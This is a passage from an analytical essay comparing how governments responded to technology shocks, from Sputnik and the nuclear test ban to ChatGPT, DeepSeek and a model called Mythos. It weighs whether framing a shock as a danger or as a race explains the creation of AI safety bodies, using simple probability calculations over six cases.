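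Public pressure may help policies that favor speed more than policies that favor safety. Signé also describes research by Schiff, who compared public discussion of AI on social media with what members of Congress talked about. Public discussion of the economics of AI influenced Congress, but discussion of its ethics did not. If this holds more generally, people who want governments to create safety bodies depend more on reaching officials directly.

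The test ban supports this. On 1 October 1957, three days before Sputnik's launch, the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957) reported that the chances of any ban had disappeared for the moment because the London disarmament talks had failed. Less than eleven months later, Eisenhower offered to stop testing. Sputnik had changed who advised him. According to Rigden, he had raised the subject in 1955 with Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, and all three opposed a ban. Teller called it "a crime against humanity". On 15 October 1957 Eisenhower met a wider group of scientists, who asked for a permanent adviser in the White House and got one. A new advisory committee later recommended a halt to testing in principle, with one member dissenting.

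The Commission lost what agenda-setting researchers Baumgartner and Jones, whom Signé discusses, call a policy monopoly. A group has a policy monopoly when it controls both how officials understand an issue and who gets to advise on it. A shock can break such a monopoly even if everyone agrees that the shock is about a rival.

An earlier Soviet shock shows what can happen when scientific advisers cannot reach the president. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised American civilian and military leaders. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed building a hydrogen bomb in response. Truman asked no scientists for their views and ordered the work in January 1950. He created a science committee the following year but never consulted it, and its members nearly resigned together. The rival was the same in 1949 as in 1957, and the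 framing was similar. Rigden clearly admires the scientists, and the bomb was a more direct threat than a satellite, but the contrast suggests that access to the president mattered a great deal.

Signé's review also helps explain what happened to Trump's testing order. Later researchers split Kingdon's window into one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and one for getting a decision. The order had passed through the first when Trump called off the signing. Getting through the second depends on who can block the measure, and a president can block his own order without persuading anybody.

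### What an outside threat does

Mark Zachary Taylor (2024), in *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, argues that threats from abroad make countries more inventive. He finds that none of the expected causes (democracy, free markets, patent laws and research subsidies) reliably produces innovation. His explanation is that people who lose out from new technology resist it. A government that fears a foreign enemy has a reason to overcome that resistance, because innovation strengthens its defences and earns the foreign currency it needs for strategic imports.

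Taylor scores countries from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where external threats do. A recent civil war, frequent strikes and high inequality lower the score, while a recent history of foreign conflict and heavy dependence on imported food and energy raise it. He compares the scores with patents, giving more weight to the ones that later patents cite most. Countries that faced greater external threats tended to innovate more.

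This supports the idea that rivalry leads to speed, and it suggests that the threat does so with or without a shock. Taiwan, one of his main examples, moved quickly without a shock like Sputnik. A capability shock may therefore matter mostly because it reminds officials of a threat they already believe in. But the evidence is a correlation, and patents measure inventions rather than agencies.

Taylor's account also does not cover safety bodies. It could be extended to them, since people who ask for testing also slow a new technology down, and a government might override them for the same reason it overrides a declining industry. That would support the boldest version of the claim. However, people who want testing do not necessarily lose from the technology, and officials may share their fears, as Bessent did over Mythos. Nobody in these cases measured whether a higher threat made officials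 less willing to listen to people who wanted testing.

### How much can six cases show?

The original comparison had four shocks. Only ChatGPT led to new bodies whose main purpose was safety, and it was also the only shock that officials did not see mainly as a race. If framing had no effect and chance decided which shock led to safety bodies, the two would still match one time in four.

Adding AlphaGo and Mythos makes six shocks, with two successes on a strict count. There are 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 ways to choose two shocks out of six, and only one is the pair of ChatGPT and Mythos, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in fifteen, or about 7 percent.

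The match isn't perfect, though, because Washington saw ChatGPT as both a danger and a reason to compete. Without ChatGPT, five shocks and one success remain, and chance alone would produce the match one time in five.

The larger problem is deciding what counts as safety. There is a strong case for counting Project Vela, because it was part of the effort to ban nuclear tests. Vela started barely inside the two-year limit, but the halt in testing came well within it and would count even if Vela did not.

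It seems fair to count both measures even though neither dealt with rockets, the technology that Sputnik had displayed, because people feared missiles for their warheads. The scientists behind the halt were not simply a safety lobby. The President's Science Advisory Committee recorded that it had also presented Argus, a plan for nuclear explosions at high altitude, to the National Security Council. ARPA carried it out in late August and early September 1958, just as Eisenhower was offering to suspend testing.

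China's 2017 plan has a weaker claim, because it set targets for regulation without creating any rules. The weakest is DeepSeek's, which rests on extra work for institutes that already existed. Each addition makes the pattern less striking:

| What counts as safety | Danger-framed shocks followed by safety measures | Rivalry-framed shocks followed by safety measures | Chance of including both danger-framed shocks by luck |
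|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new bodies after ChatGPT and Mythos | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 in 15 |
| Also Vela or the halt in testing | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 4 in 20, or 1 in 5 |
| Also China's 2017 plan | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 6 in 15, or 2 in 5 |
| Also the extra testing after DeepSeek | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 in 6, or 2 in 3 |

Adding Sputnik to the successes gives the second row. There are 20 ways to choose three shocks out of six. If ChatGPT and Mythos must be among them, the third can be any of the other four, which gives 4 in 20. The later rows work the same way.

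The second row seems the most defensible, since the halt in testing was a real restraint and the Chinese targets were not binding. But its pattern would occur by chance one time in five, so it is weak evidence. In every row, both danger-framed shocks led to safety measures. The rows differ in how often rivalry-framed shocks did, from never to three times out of four, depending on a few choices of definition.

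Even a one-in-fifteen chance of a coincidental match would not favour the frame over every alternative. ChatGPT and Mythos are also the only two shocks invented in the United States, so the inventor's nationality fits Washington's responses as well as the frame does. Trying more explanations also makes it more likely that one will fit by luck. With five unrelated explanations that each pick out two of the six shocks, the chance of at least one perfect match is 1 − (14/15)⁵, or about 29 percent.

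### Why the cases are not independent

The shocks were not independent, although these sums treat them as if they were. The United States responded to Japan through DARPA, an agency it had founded because of Sputnik. After Mythos, the United States could plan a testing programme quickly because CAISI already had agreements with developers, a legacy of the response to ChatGPT. China's 2017 plan added to the American fear of losing an AI race, which shaped how Washington later saw DeepSeek. Trump was president during the last two shocks, and David Sacks used the race argument after each.

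The observation periods also overlap. The two-year period after R1's release ends in January 2027, so counting by date alone would attribute the June 2026 testing order to DeepSeek. Only the reasons officials gave connect the order to Mythos.

Counting ChatGPT as four or five cases, one for each government, does not help much because governments copy one another, as the spread of safety institutes suggests. Britain's and France's choices are more informative because the two countries reacted differently to the same product.

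The selection of cases is also a problem. People remember a shock as a "Sputnik moment" partly because a government did something large afterwards. The table omits demonstrations that alarmed a few specialists and led to nothing, and nobody knows how officials framed them.

For these reasons, the order of events within a case is better evidence than the count of cases. In both Sunak's change of purpose in 2023 and Trump's cancelled signing in 2026, a frame appeared shortly before a decision, and the government otherwise stayed the same.

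### Can rivalry itself produce safety bodies?

Rivalry sometimes creates a need for safety measures, partly because an accident on one side could hurt the other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites as its precedent the nuclear locks that Washington told Moscow about, and notes that earlier contact between experts was critical to later cooperation. It also warns that helping China with safety could advance its AI, and suggests avoiding technical matters and working on subjects such as incident reporting. Twenty months later, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Biden and Xi had already agreed to limit the use of AI in nuclear decisions, according to Kraus.

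Joint testing is harder. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive information, which a partner could pass on or use. Because these are among the tests that safety institutes most want to run, two rivals might each build a good institute and still be unable to share much of their work.

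The other reason is distrust. In 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing on their word alone, and Sandia Lab News recalls that Americans worried someone might continue in secret. Governments that trusted each other would hardly have needed satellites to watch for explosions in space. Distrust also kept the work going longer than most of the bodies founded for speed lasted. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reports that the government spent $202 million on seismology before 1970, and that ARPA remained formally involved until 1996, as successive treaties required better detection.

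But rivalry can also end existing cooperation. China and the United States opened a joint centre on nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, says that strategic competition has since derailed the official side of this work. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, and two months later their presidents agreed on the AI channel despite the same rivalry. A channel requires less cooperation than a shared programme, which may be why they could still agree on one.

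### When do rivals build them?

The cases suggest four conditions. The first is that officials must believe the harm could reach their own country, whoever caused it. Fallout met this condition in the 1950s, and hacking did in 2026. Japan's reasoning machines never did, and nobody proposed a safety body for them.

Someone with a workable plan also needs access to the person who decides. Eisenhower's scientists and the company heads who warned Sunak had that access, but Truman's advisers did not. Access can also help people who push for speed rather than safety, since Sacks had it too.

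The measure must not appear to give the rival an advantage. Eisenhower's advisers could recommend a halt in testing partly because they thought it would preserve the American lead. Trump accepted a voluntary review of up to 30 days after balking at one of up to 90. A body that can delay a product has a harder time meeting this condition, which helps explain why so many of the new institutes rely on voluntary access.

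Finally, if the measure limits both sides, each has to be able to check on the other. A limit on how capable AI may become would require this, but a government can test its own companies' models without it, and an incident channel hardly needs it. Distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, whereas Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They think advanced AI might one day help to monitor agreements. Until governments have a similarly reliable way to check each other's AI, two that both feared the technology could still find it too risky to slow down together.
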